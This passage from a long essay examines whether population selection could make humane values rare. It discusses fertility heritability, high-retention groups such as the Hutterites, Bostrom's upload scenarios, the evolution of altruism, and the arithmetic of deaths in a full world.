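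Darwin's claims about the near future have not held up. He wrote in 1953 that practically every country except France and the United States responded to prosperity with a "positively menacing" increase in population, but many of those countries now have birth rates below replacement level. These low birth rates do not weaken his claim about instincts, because he said it applied only thousands of years ahead, and fewer than three generations have passed.

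The biologist Garrett Hardin applied the argument to conscience in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968). If a government appeals to people to have fewer children for the common good, those with the most sensitive consciences comply and the others don't. The next generation then contains proportionally more children of people who ignored the appeal, so Hardin concluded that conscience is "self-eliminating". He quoted *Can Man Control His Numbers?* (Darwin 1960), which suggested that *Homo contracipiens* would give way to *Homo progenitivus* after perhaps hundreds of generations. Hardin allowed that parents might pass on the attitude by teaching it.

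Overbreeding does not always pay. Birds that lay too many eggs can end up with fewer surviving young, because they cannot feed them all. Hardin argued that the welfare state has removed this penalty for humans, and that societies must therefore limit births by "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon". (Elinor Ostrom's work on shared resources later challenged his pessimism about voluntary arrangements.)

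Hardin went further and claimed that such appeals select against "all conscience in the long run". His argument does not support this. A conscience that stops someone from robbing a bank or dumping sewage in a river need not reduce the number of children they have, so selection against voluntary birth control would not affect it. Most small families also do not seem to come from self-denial. Summarising UN data, Università Cattolica attributes falling fertility mainly to women's education and employment, the cost of raising children, and poor parental leave and childcare. If selection reverses the decline, it will do so by favouring people who want children more, and they may be as kind as anybody else.

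### The Hutterites and the disequilibrium

Bostrom thinks that people now want fewer children than would maximise their descendants, but that this evolutionary disequilibrium would probably end if technology and social organisation stayed the same. People might come to want descendants for their own sake, or develop a strong instinctive dislike of birth control. Culture might also change faster than genes if beliefs favouring large families spread along with the families that hold them.

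Bostrom's example is the Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect that opposes all birth control and sees large families as a sign of divine blessing. The average Hutterite woman had nine children, according to a 1953 study, so the figure describes Hutterites of several generations ago. He also cites a study in which Catholic women left about 20% more descendants than women of other religions, while university-educated women left 35% fewer than women with less than seven years of schooling.

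The Hutterites show that a group within a modern society can have very high fertility, and that belief is enough to produce it. But they live among outsiders and trade in an economy that outsiders mostly run, so such a group might not keep its habits if it became large.

### How quickly could a small group take over?

Suppose 1% of the world's population belongs to a group that grows by 2% a year, while everyone else declines by 0.5% a year. The majority starts out 99 times as large as the group, and that ratio shrinks by about 2.5% a year, so the two are equal in size after ln(99)/0.025 years, or about 184 years.

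| Year | Growing group (billions) | Everyone else (billions) | Total (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | 7.92 | 8.00 |
| 50 | 0.22 | 6.17 | 6.39 |
| 100 | 0.59 | 4.80 | 5.39 |
| 150 | 1.61 | 3.74 | 5.35 |
| 184 | 3.17 | 3.16 | 6.33 |
| 250 | 11.87 | 2.27 | 14.14 |

World population falls for about 128 years before it rises again. Anyone who looked only at the total during that time would think the Malthusian prediction had failed. The group's starting size matters little, since a group that began at 0.1% of the world instead of 1% would need only another 92 years to catch up.

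The calculation assumes that everyone born into the group stays in it, but some children leave, marry outsiders and have small families. The group grows if the number of daughters per woman, multiplied by the share of them who keep the group's way of life, is above one.

With three daughters per woman, a group grows only if it loses less than two thirds of each generation. If 40% leave, 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 daughters per mother stay, and the group grows by about 2% a year over a thirty-year generation, the rate in the table. The people who leave join the majority, so in practice they would slow its decline and postpone the crossing. If 70% leave, only 0.9 daughters per mother stay, and the group shrinks by a tenth each generation.

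A Hutterite population whose women averaged nine children, about four and a half of them daughters, could lose three quarters of each generation and still grow. A group that loses 40% of each generation would grow if its women averaged three daughters but shrink if they averaged one and a half. A high-fertility group can therefore stop growing because its children leave or because those who stay have smaller families.

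### Is the wish for children heritable enough?

The main attempt to include selection in a world population forecast is Collins and Page (2018), *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*. Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait, within a particular population, that is due to genetic differences. The heritability of fertility was near zero in Danish twins born before birth rates fell, as expected if selection had already removed most of the genes that reduce fertility. It rose as high as 0.4 to 0.5 during the fall. Collins and Page suggest that new conditions, such as effective contraception, allowed differences between people that had not mattered before to affect fertility. Most estimates for modern populations range from 0.2 to 0.4.

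They started with the UN's forecasting model, in which fertility settles near a long-term average after a country completes its transition to small families. They replaced that assumption with a standard equation from animal breeding. In this equation, the change in a trait's average each generation equals the trait's heritability multiplied by the difference between the average for parents, weighted by how many children each has, and the average for the whole population.

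If women have two children on average, the average child comes from a family with more than two, because large families contain more of the children. For the spread of family sizes that Collins and Page assume (a Poisson distribution), the difference is exactly one, so the average child's family has three children. With a heritability of 0.3, fertility therefore rises by 0.3 children per generation.

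This small effect of heritability raises projected world fertility in 2100 from 1.82 to 2.21 and world population from 11.3 billion to 12.4 billion. Europe's fertility rises to 2.46. Collins and Page found less than a 5% chance that world population would stabilise this century.

Evidence since then has counted against this forecast. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick put world fertility at about 2.2 or lower in 2026, which is roughly the level Collins and Page forecast for 2100. The UN's population forecast for 2100 has fallen to 10.2 billion, according to IISD's *Global population to peak this century*. Seven years of ordinary revisions have therefore lowered the UN forecast by about as much as heritability was supposed to raise it. *Evolution, Fertility and the Ageing Population* (Collins and Richards, 2012) made an earlier prediction that did worse. It proposed that a recent rise in rich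 countries' fertility was the beginning of a broad return to above-replacement levels, but American fertility had begun a long fall in about 2009.

None of this rules out an upward push from selection. World fertility fell by about one child per woman between 1990 and 2024, roughly a generation. An upward push of 0.3 children per woman could be real and still be hard to see against that fall. The fall does show that culture and circumstances can outweigh selection for decades.

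Whether they can do so for centuries depends on how often life keeps changing in ways that reduce births. Selection favours people who have large families under present conditions. If conditions change, different people may have the large families, and selection then has to start on a new set of traits. For example, wealthier people had more children before the transition but now have fewer, at least among women. Collins and Page acknowledge that they assume no further shocks of this kind, such as virtual reality attractive enough to change how people spend time together. They also point out that people in rich countries already have almost complete control over their fertility, so a new shock would have to differ in kind from those that today's larger families have withstood. That is a reasonable argument for expecting resistance to build up, but nobody knows how many new kinds of distraction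 there are.

Hanson discussed this dispute in *How Long Will Population Fall?*, on Overcoming Bias, noting that other researchers think fertility could drop far below replacement if heredity is left out. One of the 2018 paper's two authors replied there that heritability works against the decline, and that it was fair to ask whether it would be enough to bring fertility back above replacement.

### Why inheritance may not be enough

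Researchers who expect a long population decline accept that children resemble their parents in fertility. The best statement of their case is *Intergenerational transmission is not sufficient for positive long-term population growth*, by Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues. Two of its coauthors, Dean Spears and Michael Geruso, later wrote about the prospect of depopulation for a general audience in *After the Spike* (2025).

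Their evidence is that high-fertility groups are themselves having fewer children. They used surveys from 48 mostly developing countries, which together have nearly 45% of the world's people and 60% of its births, and counted how many children women had by the age of thirty. In all but two countries the number declined between women born in the early 1950s and those born in the late 1980s. They then divided India's women into 16 groups by region, religion, education and whether they lived in a town. Fertility fell in all sixteen. (Women might simply have been having children later, but the same trend appears at older ages.)

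In the United States, religious women have more children than other women, but completed family size fell by about 20% in both groups between women born in the 1940s and those born in the 1970s. Religious groups also lose members. In one national survey, the share of people who called themselves religious fell from 57% in 1988 to 43% in 2019.

Arenberg and colleagues modeled incomplete transmission with two types of women. The retention rule above is the simplest case, in which nobody who leaves the high-fertility type comes back. They also considered a case with movement in both directions. High-fertility women have 1.2 daughters each, 80% of whom are also high-fertility. Low-fertility women have 0.33 daughters each, a quarter of whom switch to high fertility. Women from large families tend to have large families in this case, and one type is above replacement, yet the population shrinks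 by a little over 1% per generation.

This refutes the claim that a correlation between mothers and daughters is enough to guarantee growth, but it does not show that growth is unlikely. The 16 Indian groups are broad, and a sect that made up 1% of one of them could double every thirty years without noticeably changing the group's average. The category "religious" in an American survey is similarly broad and includes many people whose religion doesn't affect how many children they have.

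Selection also acts on retention, the share of children who stay in the group they were born into. Suppose every mother in a sect has three daughters, but some families lose 70% of their children and others lose 30%. The first kind shrinks by a tenth each generation, while the second more than doubles. If the difference persists between generations, perhaps because some families run stricter schools, the sect's average loss falls towards 30%. A group that is shrinking today may therefore contain a smaller one that will grow. Arenberg and colleagues allow retention to change in their model, and show that decline continues as long as fertility falls quickly enough to cancel the gain in retention.

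### Groups that keep their children

The economists Sebastian Galiani and Raul Sosa modelled this competition in a paper described in Marginal Revolution's *The fertility asymptote?* (2026). In their model, parents choose how many children to have and how much effort to put into passing on their way of life. Such models usually assume that parents in a minority try harder, since the surrounding society won't pass it on for them. Using American and global data, Galiani and Sosa find that groups with high fertility and high retention persist, gain share and eventually make the total population grow. This could happen even if average fertility stayed below replacement in every country for some time. Religious communities account for much of the change.

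The world simulation runs for ten generations, or about 250 to 300 years. No group's recent record can confirm a forecast that long, and the result depends on parents continuing to keep their children in the community as it grows. A minority that does this by living apart may find it harder when it is 40% of the country and has to supply its own surgeons, engineers and tax inspectors. It may also find it easier, because there are fewer outsiders left to join. The model at least helps identify the groups to watch, which are those with both high fertility and high retention. A community with average fertility does not grow even if it keeps almost all its children, and neither does one with huge families whose children nearly all leave.

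### How long the objection holds

The objection is strong for the rest of this century. Fertility is below replacement for most of humanity, it is falling even in high-fertility populations, and the forecasts that relied on selection have so far been too high. If biological humans return to subsistence by 2100, the cause will probably be something other than high birth rates.

There is no good basis for a confident forecast of whether the decline will continue over the next few centuries. One group that stays above the break-even point could reverse it in about two hundred years, even if the group started out too small to show up in national statistics. But new ways of living could also keep drawing the group's children away.

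Low birth rates alone cannot keep people comfortable for thousands of years, because a population that stays below replacement eventually disappears. At 1.5 births per woman, each generation is a little over 70% as large as the one before, and eight billion people dwindle to one in about 68 generations, or roughly 2,000 years. Either fertility recovers before then or humanity ends. A lasting escape from the Malthusian equilibrium would require births to stay close to replacement, with people having more children when the population is small and fewer when it is large. The present decline includes no mechanism for this adjustment. Customs or laws might provide one, but they would have to restrain every subgroup that preferred to keep growing.

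## Why would selection favour those who lack humane values?

People who want five children can be as kind as people who want one, so a return to large families would not by itself make anyone callous. The Darwinian argument also depends on premise 4, that humane conduct reduces the number of descendants an agent leaves. An agent who spends an afternoon nursing a stranger or practising the cello could have spent it earning money to raise another child, or to rent a computer to run another copy of itself.

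### How a small disadvantage adds up

Suppose again that humane agents have a disadvantage *s* of 1% per generation, and that offspring always share their parents' values. When *s* is this small, 1 − *s* is almost exactly e⁻ˢ, so after *n* generations the ratio of humane agents to rivals is about e⁻ˢⁿ times its starting value. For a 99:1 majority to become a 1:99 minority, the ratio has to shrink by a factor of 99 × 99, or 9,801. The natural logarithm of 9,801 is about 9.19, so the reversal takes about 9.19/*s* generations, or 919 when *s* is 0.01.

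| Generation | Years, if each takes 25 years | Years, if each takes a month | Humane share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 99% |
| 200 | 5,000 | 17 | 93% |
| 400 | 10,000 | 33 | 64% |
| 600 | 15,000 | 50 | 20% |
| 800 | 20,000 | 67 | 3% |
| 919 | 23,000 | 77 | 1% |

The decline starts slowly because at first there are few rivals to multiply. After 5,000 years, about as long as people have kept written records, the share with humane values has fallen only from 99% to 93%. Historians would probably miss a decline that small, so their seeing none is weak evidence against the argument.

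But selection has to push in the same direction for all 23,000 years, which is longer than farming has existed. Assadi points out that technology now changes too fast for this. A practice that gives an advantage at one level of technology has no time to spread everywhere before the next level arrives and favours a different one. If technological change slows or stops, selection may have time to work again.

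The calculation also depends heavily on exact inheritance. Suppose that 1% of callous parents' children turn out humane and 1% of humane parents' children turn out callous. With *s* still at 0.01, the humane share stops falling at about 38%. If only one child in a thousand switches, it stops at about 9%. Human children differ from their parents in character far more often than that, so a 1% disadvantage might hardly matter among humans. Uploads could copy themselves without error, which would remove this protection and also shorten the generations.

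### Which preferences would be left?

Hansson and Stuart (1990), in *Malthusian Selection of Preferences*, modelled an economy in which population size depends on available resources and selection acts on people's preferences about work, saving and consumption. They studied a "golden age", economists' term for steady growth in which quantities such as capital per person stay constant. In equilibrium, everyone has the preferences that give the greatest possible fitness, and the population is the largest the environment can sustain. Less fit types have disappeared, much as the smaller families did in the hundred-bushel society.

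Hansson and Stuart's main result is that selection favours people who save at the "golden rule" rate, which gives every generation the highest consumption it can sustain. Suppose a family puts a fixed share of each harvest back into ditches and terraces, and its long-run harvest is 100 bushels times the square root of that share. If it puts back 10%, it harvests 32 bushels and eats 28. If it puts back 60%, it harvests 77 and eats 31. It eats most, about 38 bushels, if it puts back a third. If families that eat more raise more children, those that save a third will eventually replace the others.

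As Collins explained in *Natural selection and saving* (2013), the golden rule of saving requires people to give every generation equal weight, so they would care as much about their great-grandchildren as about themselves. Most people today show less concern for the future than that, and Collins notes that Western countries save far less than the rule recommends. But caring about descendants doesn't imply caring about strangers.

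The model can't settle whether music and feasting would survive, because it assumes that consumption and fitness go together. Collins (2011), in *Consumption and fitness*, finds this reasonable over the very long term, since consumption may improve health or advertise quality. But he notes that most people in rich countries consume much more than is biologically justified. A concert ticket and a child's dinner both count as consumption, but selection would favour both only if both led to more descendants. Collins adds that the model assumes secure property. Where neighbours steal whatever a family puts aside, the family may gain nothing by saving.

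### Would our descendants know what they wanted?

Hanson cited this model in *Evolved Preferences* (1997), when he asked whether our descendants would want what we want. He later predicted, on grounds of efficiency, that they will knowingly value descendants as such. *On Evolved Values* describes human values as a big mess of opaque habits and desires, which evolution shaped without our knowing what they were for. Such habits can stop serving their purpose when conditions change. *Evolutionary Biology in Economics* (Collins, Baer and Weber, 2016) gives the example of our taste for fat and sugar, which helped people survive when calories were scarce and now makes them overeat. An agent who simply wanted descendants could notice that sugar had become cheap and eat less of it. Hanson thinks this advantage would be greatest in varied and changing surroundings.

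Hanson applies the same reasoning to generosity. Someone who builds a bridge or makes a useful discovery may help civilisation as a whole. But if the effort leaves her with fewer descendants, and the habits and institutions that supported her with fewer imitators, people will do less of this in future. He asks whether civilisation is better off with more such acts today and fewer later.

However, a biologist can understand what evolution selects for without wanting to maximise fitness. Feelings also have practical advantages over an abstract aim. A father who loves his baby gets up at three in the morning without working out whether this will increase the number of his descendants, so a miscalculation can't stop him. In *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, Robson and Robalino (2025) trace the brain's way of representing what is worth having back to a time long before hunting and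 gathering. Evolution has relied on such feelings for a long time, and Hanson doesn't show that an explicit goal would do better.

Hanson has since partly changed his mind for another reason. In *More On Evolved Values* he compares the conscious mind to a press secretary, who tries to make a good impression but doesn't make the decisions. Another part of the mind might knowingly seek long-term evolutionary influence, but the conscious mind would do better to profess something else. People declare their values, especially what they hold sacred, to show who their allies are, so agents with different allies should profess different values. Hanson concluded that highly evolved values would be closer to ours than he had thought.

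This is less comforting than it sounds, because it mainly concerns what agents would say and believe about themselves. A mind could sincerely profess a love of justice and abandon it whenever acting justly put it at a disadvantage. Hanson adds that the gap between words and deeds has to shrink when others can watch an agent's decisions closely. Under enough scrutiny, agents may find that actually being generous is the easiest way to appear so.

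### Mindless outsourcers and endless work

The two scenarios in Bostrom's paper go further, because their fittest agents may have no inner life, or none worth having. The first, "The Mindless Outsourcers", begins with uploads who make many copies of themselves. Neuroscientists then learn to separate a mind's abilities into modules and to connect modules from different minds. Modules that follow a common standard work together more easily and earn more, so standards spread. An upload who needs to do her accounts rents an arithmetic module. Later she rents a language module to put her thoughts into words, and an executive module that reads her goals and manages her affairs.

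Some uploads would prefer to do these things themselves. Bostrom compares them to people who knit their own cardigans. They would be less efficient than uploads who hired specialists, and would lose ground to them. Eventually there might be vast networks of modules, cleverer than anything alive today, with nobody in them who could enjoy the results. Bostrom thinks of this as an uninhabited society. We value a company for what it does for people, and he sees no reason to value an economy that contains companies but no people. He has no objection to minds made of silicon, provided they are conscious.

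For this to happen, outsourcing has to remain profitable until nothing like a person is left. Bostrom admits that it may not, because a mathematics module might have to fit a particular language module, and both might have to fit a particular executive, making a whole mind of roughly human size the most efficient unit. Economists give a similar explanation of why firms keep employees when they could hire contractors for every task. Bostrom replies that our kind of mind may be best only under the limits of human neurons, which can't be copied or plugged into someone else's brain. The network would also have to lack consciousness. Bostrom says we can imagine this, but he doesn't argue that joining modules together would bring it about.

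"All-Work-And-No-Fun" does not depend on any such claim about consciousness, because its workers are conscious. The fittest of them do only repetitive labour, perhaps to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output. Human employers give people weekends off partly because tired people make mistakes, but the owner of an upload could restart it every morning from a copy saved just after a holiday. If play helps humans mainly by resting them, uploads who never played would have an advantage over those who did.

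### Could play survive as a signal?

Humans danced, joked and told stories long before contraception or computers, so these habits can't be just an accident of modern wealth. One explanation is that they are costly signals. Only a healthy peacock can carry the burden of a large tail, so peahens can trust the tail as a sign of health. Similarly, a witty poem may show that its author has a quick mind. If future agents still need to prove their qualities to one another, they might keep art and humour for that purpose, even if these have no other use.

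Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that the need to impress others would preserve the activities we value. First, many displays in nature exist to attract mates, and uploads who reproduce by copying don't need mates. Second, future agents may have more efficient ways to prove themselves. A bank making a loan would rather see a customer's accounts than his Rolex, and an auditor who could inspect a mind directly would have no need to hear its poems. Third, even if wasteful displays survive, they may be worthless in themselves. The Kwakiutl of the American Northwest held ceremonies in which rival chiefs destroyed large amounts of their own wealth, and young men in gangs prove their courage by fighting.

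The argument about mates is the weakest of the three, because people also use wit and taste to choose friends, colleagues and allies, and uploads would still need those. The argument about auditors is much stronger, because a certificate could show an agent's abilities more quickly than art does, which would remove one use for art. But inspection could also favour kindness and honesty, because agents who can prove they are trustworthy may attract better partners.

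### Dying out or being outnumbered

In both scenarios, the agents who go on knitting and dancing might die out or only be outnumbered, depending partly on how fast the whole population grows. If the total in the table stays at ten billion, the humane population falls from 9.9 billion to 100 million. If the total instead grows to a trillion over the same period, the humane 1% is ten billion, slightly more than at the start.

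Bostrom doubts that humane agents could protect their property from much more powerful neighbours. He allows that if they could, they might also gain some new territory, but he expects more efficient rivals to reach most of it first.

### What farming did to farmers

Bostrom's cases are hypothetical, but Assadi's example, the spread of farming, is historical, so archaeologists can check how people fared. Assadi quotes the physiologist and writer Jared Diamond, who called the switch to farming "the worst mistake in the history of the human race".

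Much of the evidence about early farmers' health comes from their skeletons, since children who are badly fed or often ill tend to grow into shorter adults. Researchers in the 1980s found that people became shorter and showed more signs of bone disease in many places where farming began. *Evolution of Lactase Persistence* reports that later work has confirmed this, with occasional exceptions, and gives the likely causes as a greater risk of famine, a narrower diet and the infections that spread in permanent settlements.

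*Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* cites a systematic review that found that height fell in 14 analyses from Europe, Africa, Asia, the Middle East and the Americas, though it stayed the same or rose in some regions. In *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming*, Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock (2016) measured 407 skeletons from central and southeastern Europe and reported stunted growth among early farmers, followed by a gradual recovery over 6,000 years.

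Meanwhile, farming populations boomed. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* describes population growth alongside worse health as the general pattern, but stresses that newer studies show varied results, with little difference between foragers and farmers in many regions. Hunter-gatherer groups have continued to disappear since then. *Alcohol consumption, life history and extinction risk among Raute hunter–gatherers from Nepal* notes that pressure from farming or urban neighbours has often reduced their numbers, and that most of those who once lived in Australia and the Andaman Islands are gone.

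The spread of farming is therefore good evidence that fitness and welfare can diverge for thousands of years. Assadi's claim that almost nobody would have chosen farming is more plausible where health collapsed than where it barely changed.

### Where kindness came from

If humane conduct always left people with fewer descendants, it would be hard to see how so much of it evolved in humans. Biologists have several explanations, and in each of them helping others brings some reproductive advantage.

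Kin selection is one way altruism can evolve. Suppose a gene leads a woman to give her sister food that she could have used to raise one child, and the sister uses the food to raise three. The sister has an even chance of carrying the same gene, so on average the gene loses one child's worth of copies and gains one and a half. Such a gene spreads whenever the recipient's gain, multiplied by the degree of relatedness, exceeds the giver's loss. Biologists call this Hamilton's rule, and it explains why parents and siblings make sacrifices for each other.

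Another explanation is reciprocity. A hunter who shares meat today can expect a share when his own luck is bad, if he meets the same people again and they remember. Kindness may also have helped whole groups. *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* describes a common view that members of cooperative groups had more children than members of selfish ones. Collins and colleagues report a long argument among researchers over whether selection between groups is a separate force or whether kin selection gives the same results once one counts everyone who carries the gene. They also describe "strong reciprocity", a readiness to cooperate and to punish those who don't, and "parochial altruism", which combines kindness within a group with competition against other groups, sometimes including war.

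The economist Gary Becker proposed that altruism might protect altruists from harm. If an altruist will compensate victims at the offender's expense, potential offenders have a reason to leave everyone alone, including the altruist. Collins and colleagues object that this explains why altruism might survive once it exists, but not how it first spread.

These origins show that humane conduct has often increased fitness, so we can't assume that it must reduce fitness. But they don't show that it will keep increasing it. Our ancestors lived among relatives and met the same people every day, whereas someone who sends money to flood victims on another continent will never meet them. Her generosity may be like the taste for sugar, a desire that outlived the conditions in which it increased fitness. Whether selection would remove it depends on what future agents can gain from one another.

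### When caring about others pays

Economists have studied this question with models in which agents inherit preferences, act on them, and leave descendants in proportion to the results. *Evolutionarily stable preferences* (Alger, 2023) surveys about three decades of this work. Which preferences selection favours depends largely on whether agents can see each other's preferences.

In one of Alger's examples, two people fish the same lake. If one puts in effort *x* and the other *y*, the first gets a fitness of (10 − *y*/2)*x* − *x*². The more one catches, the less the other's effort is worth. Two fitness-maximisers each choose an effort of 4 and get 16. Now suppose that one of them is spiteful, and counts each unit the other gains as half a unit lost to himself. He increases his effort to 4.52. His neighbour, knowing he is spiteful, expects fewer fish and cuts back to 3.87. The spiteful man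 gets 16.02 and his neighbour gets 14.98. A few spiteful people can therefore spread among fitness-maximisers, because the fitness-maximisers mostly meet one another and get only 16.

The result changes if the sign of the interaction changes. Suppose two people are building a barn, and each one's work makes the other's more productive. The first gets (10 + *y*/2)*x* − *x*², where *x* is her own effort and *y* is her partner's. Two fitness-maximisers get 44.4 each. An altruist who values her partner's fitness a third as much as her own works harder, and her partner responds by working harder too. She gets 44.6, so altruists can spread even when they are rare. Once they are common, they get 46.9 from working with each other, while a lone fitness-maximiser among them gets 46.5. In this case premise 4 is false, because agents who care only about their own fitness end up less fit than the altruists.

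Alger shows that this holds for a broad class of interactions. Selection favours some altruism when one person's effort makes the other's more valuable, and some spite when it makes the other's less valuable. In the full world of the Malthusian argument, where resources are fixed, agents who compete for the same energy or land are in the position of the two fishermen. But they would still need colleagues, and inside a firm or a family they might be more like the barn-builders. Warmth towards partners and hostility towards rivals would fit such a world better than general indifference.

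When preferences are hidden and partners are unrelated strangers, selection favours fitness-maximisers. An altruist's good nature can't encourage her partner to work harder if he doesn't know about it, so she sacrifices fitness and gets nothing back. This is the strongest support the models give to premise 4. The auditors Bostrom imagines, who could inspect a mind directly, would therefore remove one of the conditions under which selection is sure to favour callousness.

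Even when preferences are hidden, selection doesn't favour pure self-interest if agents tend to meet others of their own type, as relatives do. It favours what Alger calls *Homo moralis*, an agent who gives some weight to her actual fitness and some to what her fitness would be if the other person acted as she does. The second weight equals the relatedness between the partners, so an agent dealing with her sibling, where relatedness is one half, would weigh the two equally. An upload working only with copies of itself would have a relatedness of one, and would act as it wanted every copy to act. Such a clan could be highly cooperative without caring about anyone outside it.

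Alger, Weibull and Lehmann find that when selection takes place in small groups, people also act as if they cared about other members of their group, because members share limited resources and face the risk of conflict with other groups. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) finds that when agents can choose whom to work with, purely selfish preferences are not sure to prevail, even though they make agents hard to exploit. Preferences for the most efficient joint outcome are not sure to prevail either.

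### Do callous people have more children today?

Surveys of living people test premise 4 more directly, and their results mostly count against it. Strimling, Vartanova and colleagues (2018) compared selfish and prosocial people in several datasets, some of which followed the same people over time. The prosocial people tended to have more children and higher incomes, although most people questioned in a further survey expected selfish people to earn more.

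Hoyer, Zeelenberg and Breugelmans (2022), in *Greed*, studied 2,367 Dutch adults. Greedy people had higher household incomes and more sexual partners, but shorter relationships and fewer children. The simple version of the argument would instead predict that they turn their extra money into extra descendants. The results for self-interest depended on how the researchers measured it. People who scored low on a questionnaire about wanting to help others had fewer children, but people who kept more for themselves when dividing money or points did not have fewer children.

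Other studies are less encouraging. *The Association between Pro-Social Attitude and Reproductive Success* measured prosociality by voluntary work in a sample of high school graduates, and found that prosocial men had more children than other men, while prosocial women had fewer than other women. Međedović and Hromatko (2025), in *Adaptiveness of dark personalities*, surveyed 690 Croatians. People with more psychopathic traits, such as a lack of empathy and guilt, had more children, but only after the researchers adjusted for age, education and other dark traits, among other things. Sadists had fewer children in every analysis.

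Counting children may also overstate the fitness of callous people. In *Is it good to be bad?*, a review of research on psychopathy, Ene, Wong and Salali (2022) find signs that any gain in fertility may come with earlier death or less investment in each child. They also discuss the theory that psychopaths are cheats who do well only while they are rare, because as cheats become common, people grow more watchful and cheats meet each other more often. If so, callousness would spread to a certain level and stop, leaving a humane majority. About 1 to 3% of people meet the clinical definition of psychopathy, which fits this theory. But they doubt that psychopaths are a distinct type, since everyone has such traits to some degree and both genes and upbringing affect them.

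These surveys make it unlikely that kindness greatly reduces the number of children people have in rich countries today, but they are far too small to detect a slight reduction. The Croatians had 1.36 children on average, with a standard deviation of 1.14, so a 1% disadvantage would be about 0.014 children. Researchers comparing two groups of equal size would need more than 100,000 people to distinguish that from chance. A 1% disadvantage would still turn a 99:1 majority into a 1:99 minority in 919 generations.

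## Would scarcity bring mass death from war, murder or execution?

Selection can make humane people rare without anyone killing them. In the darker version of the argument, scarcity also leads to violent deaths. When the world has no room for more people, someone has to die for every child born, and if medicine abolishes the peaceful ways of dying, those deaths will have to be violent.

### The arithmetic of a full world

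Suppose ten billion people fill all the available room. Doctors have cured ageing and disease, and accidents kill 0.05% of the population a year, or five million people. If the birth rate is 1% a year, a hundred million children are born annually. The population can stay at ten billion only if another 95 million people die each year, through hunger or killing, or if births fall to five million.

In a steady population of *N* people with a yearly birth rate of *b* and a yearly rate of fatal accidents of *a*, there are (*b* − *a*)*N* deaths each year beyond those from accidents. This number is zero when *b* equals *a*. The average life lasts 1/*b* years.

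| Births per 1,000 people | Births a year | Accidental deaths | Other deaths | Average life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 million | 5 million | 95 million | 100 years |
| 5 | 50 million | 5 million | 45 million | 200 years |
| 1 | 10 million | 5 million | 5 million | 1,000 years |
| 0.5 | 5 million | 5 million | none | 2,000 years |

Couples have two children on average in every row, since each generation exactly replaces the last. People in the first row live about a century, and nearly all of them die of starvation or violence, while people in the last row live about two thousand years. People in the peaceful world can still have families, but they have to stop at two children or wait a very long time between them.

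Births might fall that far without any pressure. The philosopher Max More, in *Overcoming Population Arguments to Living Longer*, quotes the demographer S. Jay Olshansky, who expected a birth rate of about ten per thousand, the rate in the table's first row, if people stopped dying. According to Fight Aging!'s *Superlongevity Without Overpopulation*, Olshansky presented the calculation to the President's Council on Bioethics to show that an immortal American population would grow more slowly than the American population did in the baby boom after the Second World War. It would double in about 80 years. Fight Aging!'s *There is No Overpopulation* describes a similar projection, in which nobody ages after fifty and a population of 9.1 million grows to 13.3 million in half a century.

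These figures count against the fear that longer lives would cause a crisis within decades, but not against the Malthusian argument, because a population that doubles every 80 years grows more than 5,000-fold in a thousand years. Growth would eventually stop without any killing, however, if the number of births per year stayed constant instead of the birth rate. With a hundred million births a year and an average life of two thousand years, the population would level off at 200 billion, which would take twenty times as much room.

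The amount of violence in the first row has no precedent. According to the notes to the philosopher William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, the Second World War killed 2.6% of the world's people, and Genghis Khan's conquests killed more than 10% on one popular estimate. Deaths in the Second World War averaged about 0.43% of the world's people a year over six years. Violence in the first row would have to kill 0.95% every year, more than twice that rate, with no periods of peace. Occasional wars wouldn't be enough, because a population growing by 0.95% a year would replace the losses of the Second World War in under three years and a loss of 10% in eleven.

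So mass killing follows only if the preventive check fails, as it might if selection favours people who want large families. Even then, hunger could cause most of the deaths.

### Execution, and the deletion of copies

A state might also execute people for having a child without a licence. Such a law would work by deterring births, so the better it worked, the fewer people it would kill. If the threat prevented all but one in a thousand of the 95 million surplus births, the state would balance births and deaths by executing 95,000 people a year. If the threat prevented none of them, the state would have to execute 95 million, and would have good reason to try something else. Fines or compulsory contraception could also lower births without killing anyone, though compulsory contraception would be a grave intrusion. Scarcity might therefore explain why a state limited births, but not why it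 chose death as the punishment.

It isn't clear what counts as a death for uploads. Suppose a firm starts a thousand copies of an accountant every morning and deletes them every evening. If each deletion is a death, the firm kills 365,000 people a year, and each of them lives for only a day. But deletion might instead count as memory loss, because the original accountant is still running and has all of the copies' memories except those of a single day at work. In that case she has lost no more than a patient who cannot remember the day of an operation.

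That comparison is much less convincing for a copy who has been running for thirty years. She may have a husband and friends whom the original has never met, and deleting her would destroy memories that exist nowhere else. It also matters whether she agreed to it. Anyone counting deaths among uploads therefore has to decide how far a copy must diverge before it becomes another person. A sensible count would probably include the thirty-year copy and exclude one deleted a second after it started, but there is no obvious place to draw the line between them.

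Uploads could also reduce their numbers without deleting anyone. In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković cites Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which minds send copies of themselves on long journeys and the copies that are willing merge again afterwards. An owner who ran short of computers could also pause a copy and store it, which should take far less energy than running it. But a copy that nobody ever restarts is no better off than if it had died.

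### How violent were people who lived at subsistence?

Hunter-gatherers lived close to subsistence for most of human history, without governments to keep the peace. In *Did Warfare Among Ancestral Hunter-Gatherers Affect the Evolution of Human Social Behaviors?*, the economist Samuel Bowles (2009) estimated how many of them died in war. He counted as war any event in which members of one group banded together to injure members of another, including ambushes and revenge killings. He excluded farmers, herders and people who hunted on horseback. He also excluded archaeological sites with fewer than ten skeletons, and sources he thought unreliable or unrepresentative, for instance because most of the fighting was against modern farmers.

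War accounted for an average of 14% of deaths in the fifteen archaeological and eight ethnographic sources that remained. Bowles's individual figures include no war deaths at Gobero in Niger, 30% among the Ache of Paraguay before outside contact, and 46% at a prehistoric site in Nubia. A nearby Nubian site of the same age has 3%. With so few sites, one massacre can change the average, and we can't tell from most sites whether violent deaths were typical of the century or happened in a brief outbreak.

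Even at 14% of deaths, war was not the main limit on these populations. If 3% of adults died each year, war killed about 0.4% of adults a year, less than half the rate required in the first row of the table. A forager band that avoided war would still have lost most of the same people to disease, hunger and accidents.

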